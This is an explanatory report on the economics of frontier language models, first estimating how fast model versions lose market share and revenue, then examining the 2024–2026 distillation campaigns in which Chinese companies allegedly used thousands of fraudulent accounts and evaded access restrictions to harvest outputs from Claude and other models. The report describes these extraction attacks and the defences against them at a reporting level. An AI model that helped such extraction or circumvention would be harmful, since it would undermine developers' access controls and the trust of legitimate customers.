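Customers take about five and a half weeks to get halfway through adjusting to a new set of options. The technical part of switching is much quicker. In Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), a reporter tried a router, a service that sends each request to a suitable model, and was using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in under 30 seconds. The rest of the delay comes mainly from testing a new model on one's own tasks and adapting software to it. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, also found that adoption of a new model is rapid at first and settles within weeks.

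### Who takes the lost share

Rival releases are too frequent for their timing to show what causes the decline. Over its life, a leading version faces a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks. Its share falls by 0.26 log points on average in the four weeks after such a release, and by 0.24 in the rare four-week periods without one. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at who gained the share that each version lost.

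They assume that each product has a certain appeal to customers and that its share equals its appeal divided by the total appeal of all the products on offer. A version's share can then fall because its own appeal drops or because the total rises. They can't observe the total directly, so they infer it from an anchor group of versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices did not change that week. They assume that the appeal of these versions is constant, so only a rise in the total can reduce their combined share.

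Suppose the anchor group falls from 20 percent of the market to 19 percent in a week. Its share has shrunk by a twentieth, so total appeal must have risen by about 5 percent. If a version's share falls from 10 percent to 9.5 percent in the same week, it has also shrunk by a twentieth, and the rise in total appeal explains the whole loss. If it falls to 9 percent, about half of the loss comes from a drop in the version's own appeal. The authors then divide the rise in total appeal among the products that caused it, whether new or old.

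They applied this method to the 28 frontier versions that were still on sale a year after launch. On average, newer versions from rival developers took 84 percent of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took 14 percent. Free services and small models outside the main data took 6 percent. The remaining items were small and roughly cancelled out. These estimates change under different assumptions.

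| Assumption | Lost to newer rival versions | Lost to the developer's own newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 84% | 14% |
| Anchor group excludes versions that are slowing down or about to retire | 81% | 11% |
| Frontier versions chosen only from each week's new releases | 68% | 9% |
| Customers tend to stay with one developer | 79% | 36% |
| The same, over the plausible range of that tendency | 70–86% | 15–62% |

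The fourth row corrects an unrealistic assumption in the main method, that a new version draws customers from all existing versions in proportion to their shares. Someone who has built a product around Anthropic's tools may switch more readily to the next Claude than to a Google model. Allowing for this raises the share of the loss that goes to the developer's own newer versions to about a third. The two columns then add up to more than 100 percent because the old version's estimated appeal also rises, which offsets part of the loss.

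The estimate also depends on the minimum age set for the anchor group. With any minimum between 12 and 45 weeks, newer rivals account for 76 to 90 percent of the loss. With a minimum of a year, their share drops to 53 percent, and a fall in the version's own appeal explains most of the rest. No version is that old in the first year of the data, so this estimate rests on fewer and less typical weeks. With only 28 versions, chance alone gives a range of 63 to 112 percent. "Four fifths" is therefore a rough figure, but rivals are the main cause under all of these assumptions.

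### Where price competition appears

By this accounting, price cuts on versions already on sale explain almost none of the loss. List prices change in only 3.5 percent of version-weeks, and among heavily used versions they rise as often as they fall. Price competition is still strong, but most of it comes through new versions. These offer more for the same money, so the price of a given level of capability falls by 71 percent a year. If a rival wins customers by launching a new version at a low price, the method attributes the loss to the rival's release.

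Korinek and McKelvey used prices on the same marketplace and found an even steeper decline, about 97 percent a year per token. Part of the difference is probably that they tracked only the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhang and colleagues weighted prices by what customers used.

Axios reports that the average cost of a token has dropped sharply since mid-May 2026 as frontier developers cut prices to win back customers. The accounting provides little evidence about this period. It includes only versions with a full year of sales, so all of them went on sale by October 2025, and the cuts overlap with at most five months of any version's first year. Price cuts on existing versions could matter more in future data.

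### The decay formula

Zhang and colleagues also derived the speed of the decline from three quantities:

rate of decline = sensitivity of demand to capability × (1 − own share) × yearly growth of the frontier

They estimated the sensitivity by comparing the shares of versions with different capability, after adjusting for price, speed, developer and other features. It comes to 2.74 log points per unit of capability, so a version that is one unit more capable than an otherwise similar one has about fifteen times its share. The frontier advances by 1.03 units a year. If rivals keep pace with it, the appeal of each rival grows by 2.74 × 1.03, or about 2.82 log points a year, while the appeal of the fixed version stays the same. Total appeal grows slightly more slowly because the fixed version is part of it. The factor (1 − own share) makes that correction. The average frontier version has 1.6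 percent of the market in its first year, which gives

2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.78 log points a year.

At that rate, a version keeps about 6 percent of its share after a year. In the accounting, which uses neither the sensitivity nor the growth of the frontier, a version lost 2.56 log points to other products, so the formula's estimate is 8 percent too high.

The formula also explains why the speed differs between uses. Customers who write code care more about capability (a sensitivity of about 3) than people playing trivia games (about 0.5), and model versions lose share much faster in programming than in trivia. Across twelve uses, the measured rates average about 0.96 times the predicted ones, but the predictions can be far off for individual uses. The formula predicts a fall of 0.059 log points a week in programming, where the actual fall was 0.081, and a fall of 0.032 in translation,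 where there was none.

Among comparable releases, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between how strong a new rival was and how much an existing version lost after the rival's release, although the formula implies that stronger rivals take more customers. They attribute this to overlap between releases, since the eight weeks after one release contain about three others. That is plausible, but it means the evidence supports the formula as an average over many releases and not as a prediction for any one of them. The sensitivity also fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, possibly because the most popular versions have become more alike. If it keeps falling while the frontier advances at the same pace, versions will hold their share for longer.

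### Versions and carried-forward capability

Zhang and colleagues settle on a depreciation rate of 3.2 log points a year for a model version, within a range of 2.4 to 3.6. The low end comes from versions still on sale after a year, a sample that leaves out those that did worst. The high end comes from the week-by-week decline of all frontier versions.

The capability that a developer carries into its next versions loses value much more slowly, at an estimated 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year. The estimate is based on 47 occasions when a release moved a developer ahead of its previous position relative to the five leading developers. The average gain was 0.51 units in the month of the release, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year.

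This estimate is much weaker than the one for versions. Its 90 percent interval runs from 0.17 to 1.42 log points a year, and a stricter definition of a jump gives an interval that includes zero. It is also indirect, because it tracks a developer's lead. A developer whose rivals have caught up can still train a competitive model, which a newcomer cannot, so the value of its know-how may last longer than its lead. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues could detect no decline within a year in the extra revenue that a jump brings, though that estimate is imprecise too.

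Official statistics have no rate for models, so the closest comparisons are with software, research and the servers that run the models.

| Asset | Depreciation, log points a year | Value left from $100 after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2 | $4 |
| Carried-forward capability | 0.5–0.7 | $50–61 |
| Packaged software | 0.80 | $45 |
| Software a firm writes for itself | 0.40 | $67 |
| Research by software publishers | 0.25 | $78 |
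| Research by scientific research firms | 0.17 | $84 |
| Servers, in company accounts | 0.28–0.33 | $72–76 |

A model version loses value about ten times as fast as the servers it runs on, so spreading its cost over the life of the hardware would greatly overstate the version's value. Capability carried forward from one version to the next depreciates at a rate between the two official rates for software, which suggests that those rates would suit it reasonably well. It still depreciates two to four times as fast as the rate used for research in official statistics.

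There is little evidence for the software depreciation rates. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates an asset's annual rate by dividing a standard factor by the asset's service life. For software the factor is 1.65, an average for equipment that economists derived largely from the resale prices of goods such as tractors, trucks and metalworking machines. BEA assumes packaged software lasts three years, which gives a rate of 1.65 ÷ 3, or 55 percent a year. BEA states that it set software service lives "judgmentally" in 1999.

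Applying the same method to the actual service lives of models would not work either, because developers keep old versions available long after most customers have left. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish the dates on which they stop serving old versions. The median version is available for 16 months, which under this method gives a loss of 1.24 log points a year, or 71 percent. But when a developer announces a version's retirement, typically 11 months after its release, the version has 2.5 percent of its peak share and has already earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on the platform.

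These rates determine how much of a developer's spending adds to its capital and how much only replaces losses. If investment grows at a steady rate g and the asset depreciates at rate δ, the share of investment that adds to the stock is g/(g + δ). For versions, with investment growing by 0.5 to 1 log point a year, this share is between 14 and 24 percent. By the authors' calculation, 24 percent of Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025 added to its capital if all of it went into versions, and 42 percent if half of it went into carried-forward capability. No developer publishes the split, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer. Korinek and McKelvey's proposal to record training as investment in model capital would need both depreciation rates and an estimate of the split.

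### A smaller share of a larger market

A version can lose most of its market share and still earn as much as before. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. For example, a version that starts with 12 percent of a $10 million market and ends with 1 percent of a $120 million market earns $1.2 million at both points. In the data, the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than in its fourth week.

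This result depends on OpenRouter's unusual growth. Its paid revenue has grown much faster than the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic. If the market had grown only as fast as those companies, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent in its first year. If frontier versions are chosen only from each week's new releases, revenue falls by 39 percent even on OpenRouter. The share is the right measure of depreciation, but a developer repays its investors in dollars, and its dollar revenue depends on growth that may not continue.

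A model can also lose share without losing customers. Fradkin found that some new models mainly attract new users while others mainly take them from competitors. If all the new users in a growing market choose the latest version, older versions lose share even if every existing customer stays. In the data on individual applications, the mix of models within each one does change, but some of that change is new work going to new models.

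### Customers who switch less easily

People use OpenRouter because they want to be able to switch models. The marketplace does not include large companies with negotiated contracts or model developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. The measured rates therefore apply to the part of the market where customers can leave most easily.

Zhang and colleagues expect the parts of the market missing from the OpenRouter data to differ from it in opposite directions. A company that has spent months testing a model for its own systems will probably keep it longer. Developers' own products usually move everyone to a new model on its release day, so old versions lose users there at least as fast. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports frequent turnover among the leading models, but also that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. More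 firms were using several models than before, which Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues interpret as experimentation. These findings are compatible with the rapid decline on OpenRouter, because a firm that relies on one model can still replace it with another, but they suggest that many firms do not shift work between models from day to day.

### How quickly a version must earn its cost

Zhang and colleagues calculate the present value of a version's expected future revenue after its fourth week, assuming that its share falls as is typical and discounting by 10 percent a year. If the market grows by 1 to 1.5 log points a year, roughly as fast as the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, that value is 0.53 to 0.65 times the version's annualized revenue in week four, or six to eight months of revenue at that rate.

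To repay a training cost F, the version's revenue after the cost of serving it must be at least F. If 60 percent of revenue remains after that cost, 0.6 × 0.65 × R ≥ F in the faster-growing market, so R must be at least 2.6 times F. In the slower one, 0.6 × 0.53 × R ≥ F, so R must be at least 3.1 times F. A training run that costs $500 million therefore pays for itself if the version is earning $110 million to $130 million a month, depending on the market, within about a month of its launch. R has to be 4.2 times F if the market does not grow, and 1.4 times F if it grows as fast as OpenRouter.

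The margin matters just as much, and the 60 percent figure is an assumption because outsiders cannot observe the margins on individual closed models. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI kept only about 30 percent of its revenue after inference costs during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model, partly because it served a very large number of free users. At a 30 percent margin, the required revenue doubles to between 5.1 and 6.3 times the training cost.

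OpenAI took in about $6 billion in those four months, which left around $2 billion after inference. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, so by this comparison GPT-5 did not repay its cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that models generally do repay their cost, and that the company loses money only because it is already paying for a larger successor. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year. This leaves out the cost of serving customers. If the margin after that cost were 60 percent, the model would still earn back its training cost with $20 million to spare, but at 30 percent it would fall $40 million short.

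Much of this disagreement is about what to include in the cost. Zhang and colleagues had cost estimates for the final training runs of ten closed versions. At a 60 percent margin, the median version earned 2.6 times the cost of its final run, with a range of 0.1 to 28 times. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as on the final runs of the versions they released that year. A typical version can therefore earn back the cost of its final run more than twice over and still fall far short of covering the related research.

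### Why developers keep investing

Developers do not expect a single version to cover all their costs. They usually release several versions from one pretrained base, the model produced by the first and largest stage of training, which spreads the cost of the base over all of them. Judging by the share of spending on final runs, most of the research also goes into carried-forward capability, which continues to earn money through later versions. Sevilla and colleagues add that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and help a company raise money for the next one, which may earn far more. They also note that contracts with large companies tend to last longer, and that models can stay relevant for longer than GPT-5 did.

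A company that already has customers does worse if it stops investing. Zhang and colleagues applied their formula to a developer with 27 percent of the market that stops releasing new versions while its rivals keep pace with the frontier. Its market share falls by 2.07 log points a year, which leaves about an eighth of the original share after twelve months. Even if every developer of closed models stopped, each would still lose about 0.53 log points a year to improving open-weight models. Part of the return on a new version is therefore the revenue that the developer would otherwise have lost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developers still invest less than would be best for society, because customers gain more from better models than developers can charge them.

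## Learning from a rival's outputs: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

A new model also benefits its developer's competitors, because they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. In 2026, American developers and three US government agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on a very large scale. Their accusations include the companies' names and counts of their exchanges with the models, which is unusually specific evidence of a spillover. The size of the companies' gains is much harder to establish.

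### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a large network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on 10,000 test images. A smaller network, the student, made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to each possible digit. These probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone. If the teacher gives a particular 2 a small chance of being a 3 and a far smaller chance of being a 7, the student learns which digits look alike.

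With language models, the distiller collects prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and discards the bad ones, such as code that does not run. It then trains the student to predict the teacher's answers token by token. The error for each token is −log q, where q is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced. The error is 0.69 if q is 0.5 and 0.11 if q is 0.9, so reducing it makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

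A distiller that can see the teacher's probabilities can use a more informative error, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which compares the teacher's probability pᵢ with the student's probability qᵢ for every possible token i. A distiller that can't see the teacher's probabilities has to estimate them by asking the same question many times. It takes around 400 tries to estimate a probability of 20 percent to within about two percentage points.

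A strong teacher model can also supply the tasks and scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A distiller that uses a rival's model this way gets that model's assessments of what makes a good answer, which may be worth more than the answers themselves.

Selling access to a model instead of its weights only partly avoids Arrow's paradox, because the answers are also information, which a customer can store and train on. A distiller gets a lasting asset from the same tokens an ordinary customer buys, so the developer would probably charge it more if it could. It usually charges both the same price because it can't easily tell them apart.

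### Permitted and prohibited distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and many open-weight licences let anyone train on the model's outputs. The dispute is about training competing models on a closed model's answers, which the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, distinguishes authorised from unauthorised distillation and objects to firms that use deception or get around access controls to reproduce a competitor's capabilities.

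The line between ordinary use and distillation is less clear in practice. A software company that uses Claude to write its code benefits from the model as Anthropic intends, even if the company also makes AI models. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool both for internal programming and to collect training data. Its engineers may have benefited from both uses, but only the second is distillation.

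### The accusations

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The exchanges went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

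MiniMax ran the largest of the three campaigns, with over 13 million exchanges, mainly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and on image recognition. DeepSeek had just over 150,000, but in some of them it asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric or to write out the reasoning behind an answer Claude had already given. In others it asked Claude to replace politically sensitive questions with ones that would pass censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the replacements to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

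Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Application builders on OpenRouter take weeks to switch, but a distiller has no product to adapt and can begin collecting answers on the day of release.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), based on a Reuters report, described this as the largest such campaign against Anthropic that the company knew of.

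In an advisory on 8 September, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory covers more developers and a longer period than Anthropic's accounts. But the agencies may have relied partly on the American developers' own records, so their findings about Claude may not be independent evidence.

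Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence. It matched account records to the companies, sometimes to particular employees, and other firms in the industry confirmed some of its findings. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic published its counts and conclusions without the records, so SCSP treats the numbers as allegations by the provider. The numbers are also lower bounds for different periods, so they don't show which company distilled the most overall.

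The advisory accuses DeepSeek of taking data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the dates don't all fit. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before at least eight of the twelve came out. These later models include Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, after the stated period had ended. Their data could have gone into updates of V3 and R1, or into their successors, but not into the original versions that made DeepSeek famous. The broader accusation could still be true, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but the mismatch makes the advisory a less reliable guide to which data went into which model.

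### The replies

None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge about R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on the model along with the reviewers' correspondence. DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but they acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems.

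The Chinese government has been more outspoken. Its foreign ministry called the September advisory "unfounded accusations and smears", as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry gave a more substantive reply, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, that some of them have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that the accusations have no legal basis. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss the matter in talks the two governments have agreed to hold.

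The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its examples are of American firms distilling Chinese models that are open to everyone. Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts on a closed service. The ministry did not explain those accounts in its statement.

### What the answers cost

Anthropic did not publish token counts, so any cost estimate needs assumptions. If an average exchange produced 3,000 output tokens and the distillers paid $25 per million, roughly what a developer might charge for a high-end model, the exchanges that Anthropic has attributed would have cost the following amounts.

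| Company | Exchanges | Output tokens (assumed) | Cost (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.45 billion | $11,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 10.2 billion | $255,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 39 billion | $975,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 86.4 billion | $2.2 million |

At 3,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account come to 48 billion tokens and $1.2 million. The cost would be $400,000 at 1,000 tokens per exchange and $4 million at 10,000. Developers also charge for the text that customers send, which can be long in programming because the model has to read existing code. If each exchange included 20,000 input tokens at $5 per million, they would add $1.6 million, for a total of $2.8 million. The companies may have paid less than list prices, since the agencies report that the companies saved money by sharing bulk subscriptions.

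Even the higher total is less than a thousandth of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025. Anthropic may have received a few million dollars for the answers, but they could be worth far more to a rival. If a skilled person paid $50 an hour took half an hour to write each one, 16 million answers would cost $400 million. This overstates the saving, because no company would pay people to write so many answers, but it shows why a distiller would prefer to buy them from a model.

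Cheap answers from a rival's model do not replace pretraining, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from trillions of tokens of text. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 48 billion tokens in this example are about 0.3 percent of that. A student model also needs a capable base before it can make much use of a teacher's examples.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But in tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's style much more than its abilities. Gudibande and colleagues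 concluded that starting from a stronger base model was a better way to improve open models.

DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for V3 is the price of renting chips for the final training run, and its technical report says that this leaves out earlier research and experiments. The agencies call the figure misleading because it also omits the true cost of data acquired by distillation. The figure does understate the cost of building V3, but buying the distilled answers would add little at the prices assumed above. Even a hundred times as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost about $1.1 million. The larger omissions are DeepSeek's own experiments and, if the agencies are right, the money that American developers spent to create the teacher models.

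### How much of the progress distillation explains

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development and not a supplement to it. The scale is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would have been without it, particularly as the data was so cheap that even a small improvement would have justified buying it.

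Anthropic makes the more moderate claim that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since a rival that can catch up by its own efforts is a worse sign for its business than one that cheats. Just Security makes a weaker claim that is easier to accept, that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. SCSP recognises real engineering progress in China and states that test scores can't separate it from gains from distillation.

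Chinese models did most of their catching up with American ones before or at the very start of the period that the advisory covers. SCSP uses an Epoch AI chart that combines more than 50 tests into one index. By approximate readings from the chart, the best Chinese model was 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and three points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown to nine points, during a year in which, according to the agencies, several of the companies were distilling heavily. This suggests that distillation alone does not explain how the gap narrowed, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the gap might have widened more without distillation and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

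In a narrower case, the agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 scores 163 in the SCSP comparison, and Kimi K3 scores 158. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 was already public by 22 July, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "pretty good" in an interview. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* that Brockman also said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Unless Moonshot had earlier access to Fable 5, it had about six weeks to collect the answers, train on them and release Kimi K3. That is enough time for the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining before Fable 5 was on sale.

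Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, is consistent with some distillation of this kind. It covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and the only case it describes involving Fable- or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation.

The late stages of training can matter a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it solved 47 percent of the problems in an American high-school mathematics competition. A second copy, which learned from R1's written solutions, solved 73 percent. Distillation was cheaper and worked much better, but only because a stronger model already existed. DeepSeek concluded that pushing the frontier forward would still require better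 base models and more reinforcement learning.

That experiment used a small student and a teacher that DeepSeek owned, whose full reasoning was visible. The gain could be quite different for a large model that learns from a rival's summarised answers. To measure it, a laboratory would have to train the same base model twice, once with the rival's answers and once with the best data it could produce itself. The accused companies are best placed to run this test, but they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic's February account contains no such test.

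Spending data offer another check. If a company had replaced most of its own research with rivals' outputs, its final training runs should make up an unusually large share of its research spending. Denain and Wu reported estimates that, compared with OpenAI's, this share was more than twice as large at MiniMax but only slightly larger at Z.ai. Both Chinese companies still used most of their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The figures stop in 2025, before much of the activity in the accusations, and some of the synthetic data may have come from American models. Still, they make it unlikely that either company relied mainly on copying.

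Distillation most plausibly shortened the later stages of development, especially for reasoning and coding, at companies that could already train strong models. In Teece's framework, the teacher's answers were valuable to companies that had the complementary assets, namely chips, a good base model and skilled staff. The size of the effect could still fall anywhere in a wide range, and the agencies' word "core" is at the top of it.

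### What the defences cost

Developers can make their models' answers less useful for training, make access harder to get, or wait before selling access to a new model. Each of these measures makes the product worse for paying customers.

A developer can hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or show only a summary. This removes some of the most useful training material, since a student model learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. But customers use the reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong, and a hospital or a bank may want to keep it as a record. Developers can also withhold token probabilities. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that Google has stopped providing them for Gemini generations after 2.5, that xAI's current Grok models return none, and that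 Anthropic's interface never offered them. Fear of distillation is one plausible reason. Without token probabilities, legitimate users lose a way to see how sure a model is, and researchers who measure whole distributions of answers now depend on a single provider.

Restricting access has more obvious drawbacks. Anthropic gives up all commercial sales in China, citing national security. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts often came through those programmes. This makes signing up harder for honest newcomers, who may later become large customers.

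Automated detection can also flag mostly honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 99 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the other accounts. It would flag 99 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers, so only about one flagged account in a hundred would belong to a distiller. A developer could review the flagged accounts by hand or look for groups of accounts that act together, as Anthropic does, but both take time.

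The harm from such mistakes depends on how the developer treats suspected distillers. The three agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to them, so that the data is less useful for training. A customer who gets a deliberately weakened answer by mistake may never learn why its software failed, and other customers who hear of the practice may trust the service less. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that reduce the value of outputs for distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers. It has not shown that this is possible for coding, where the best answer for a customer is usually also the best training example for a student model.

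The third defence is delay. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the leading closed laboratories to offer their best models through programming interfaces later than in their own products, partly to avoid distillation and partly to save scarce computing capacity for uses with higher margins. Using data from the OpenRouter marketplace, Zhang and colleagues found that the appeal of rival models grows by about 2.8 log points a year, or 0.7 in three months. At that rate, a version that reached the marketplace three months late would start with about half the share it would otherwise have had. The developer could make up some of the loss by selling the model in its own products in the meantime, but companies that build on its interface might move to a rival.

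Partial blocking may not help much either. If Anthropic had blocked nine tenths of the exchanges it attributed to Alibaba, 2.9 million would still have gone through, not far short of the total for Moonshot's entire campaign. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about American defences in general. Still, blocking raises a distiller's costs and slows it down, which matters for models that lose half their market share in twelve weeks. Anthropic also argues that training on extracted data at scale takes advanced chips, and that limits on chip exports therefore restrict distillation too.

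### The law

A developer's simplest legal claim is for breach of contract, since its terms of service forbid training a competitor on its outputs. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a distiller that got its answers through someone else's account may never have agreed. Even a developer that proved a breach would have to prove how much money it lost and then collect it from a company in China. Closing the accounts is much faster than suing, but it doesn't recover the data.

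Copyright does little to help developers prevent distillation. American law protects only works with a human author, so an answer a model writes in response to a short prompt usually has no copyright. OpenAI's terms give any rights that do exist to the customer. A developer that claimed to own every answer would also alarm its customers, who want to own the code and documents they pay for.

Trade secret law is more promising but unsettled. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which includes misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A distiller could argue that studying a product's answers is reverse engineering, and that answers sent to millions of customers are not secret. A developer could reply that lying to open an account is misrepresentation. The closest precedent may be *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which concerned insurance quotes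 from a secret database. Anyone could look up the quotes one at a time on a public website, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that using software to collect millions of them could still be misappropriation, because together they reproduced a large part of the database. The analogy is imperfect because a student model learns to behave like its teacher without reconstructing the teacher's weights.

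Government action faces the same uncertainty. Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit significant theft of trade secrets, but the government would first have to decide that distillation is such a theft. The White House has so far concentrated on cooperation. Michael Kratsios, its chief science and technology adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of industrial-scale distillation in an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he planned to share information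 with American developers and help them coordinate their defences, while the administration looked for ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

Developers disagree about how far the law should go. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models, but Constantin reports in The Next Web that he wants a crackdown on distillation. NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta and the start-up investor Y Combinator, calls for targeted legal and commercial frameworks instead of sweeping restrictions on useful techniques. Several signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build on open models, so they gain when good models are cheap.

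### The case for letting American companies distil

Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, goes further and argues that smaller American developers of open-weight models should also be free to distil the frontier models (Slashdot, *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?*, 2026). He wants companies to buy access openly and train on the answers they receive, and he does not defend the use of stolen credentials. He thinks a developer oversteps when it dictates what customers may do with those answers. He also points out that the closed developers trained their models on human writing without asking permission. Fortune (2026) noted Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims alongside the company's complaint about the Chinese companies.

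In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that some of the advances American developers make at the frontier reach Chinese open models indirectly, and that Western companies then build on those models because they are cheap and adaptable. Under the current rules, American start-ups that obey the terms of service depend on foreign companies that ignore them. Sequoia suggests that the United States could allow access for training after a delay and for a fee, but does not specify how long the delay should be.

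Tan's comparison with copyright doesn't settle the economic question, because two wrongs could both reduce the incentive to create. His better argument is that distillation makes the future he fears less likely, one in which a single company has the best researchers and the most capital and gets far ahead of everyone else. He also accepts that frontier developers must keep a price premium high enough to sustain their business, and calls the balance "a tightrope".

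Whether the balance is possible depends on how quickly a developer earns its money. The OpenRouter estimates imply that a version collects roughly 54 to 61 percent of its remaining value in the six months after its fourth week on sale, if its revenue declines at a steady rate and the market grows about as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic have. A six-month wait before legal distillation would protect that part. After that, the developer would lose only the customers who preferred a distilled model, and the licence fee would offset some of the loss. A twelve-month wait would protect about 79 to 85 percent, but by then better models would be available and the answers would be much less useful for training a student model.

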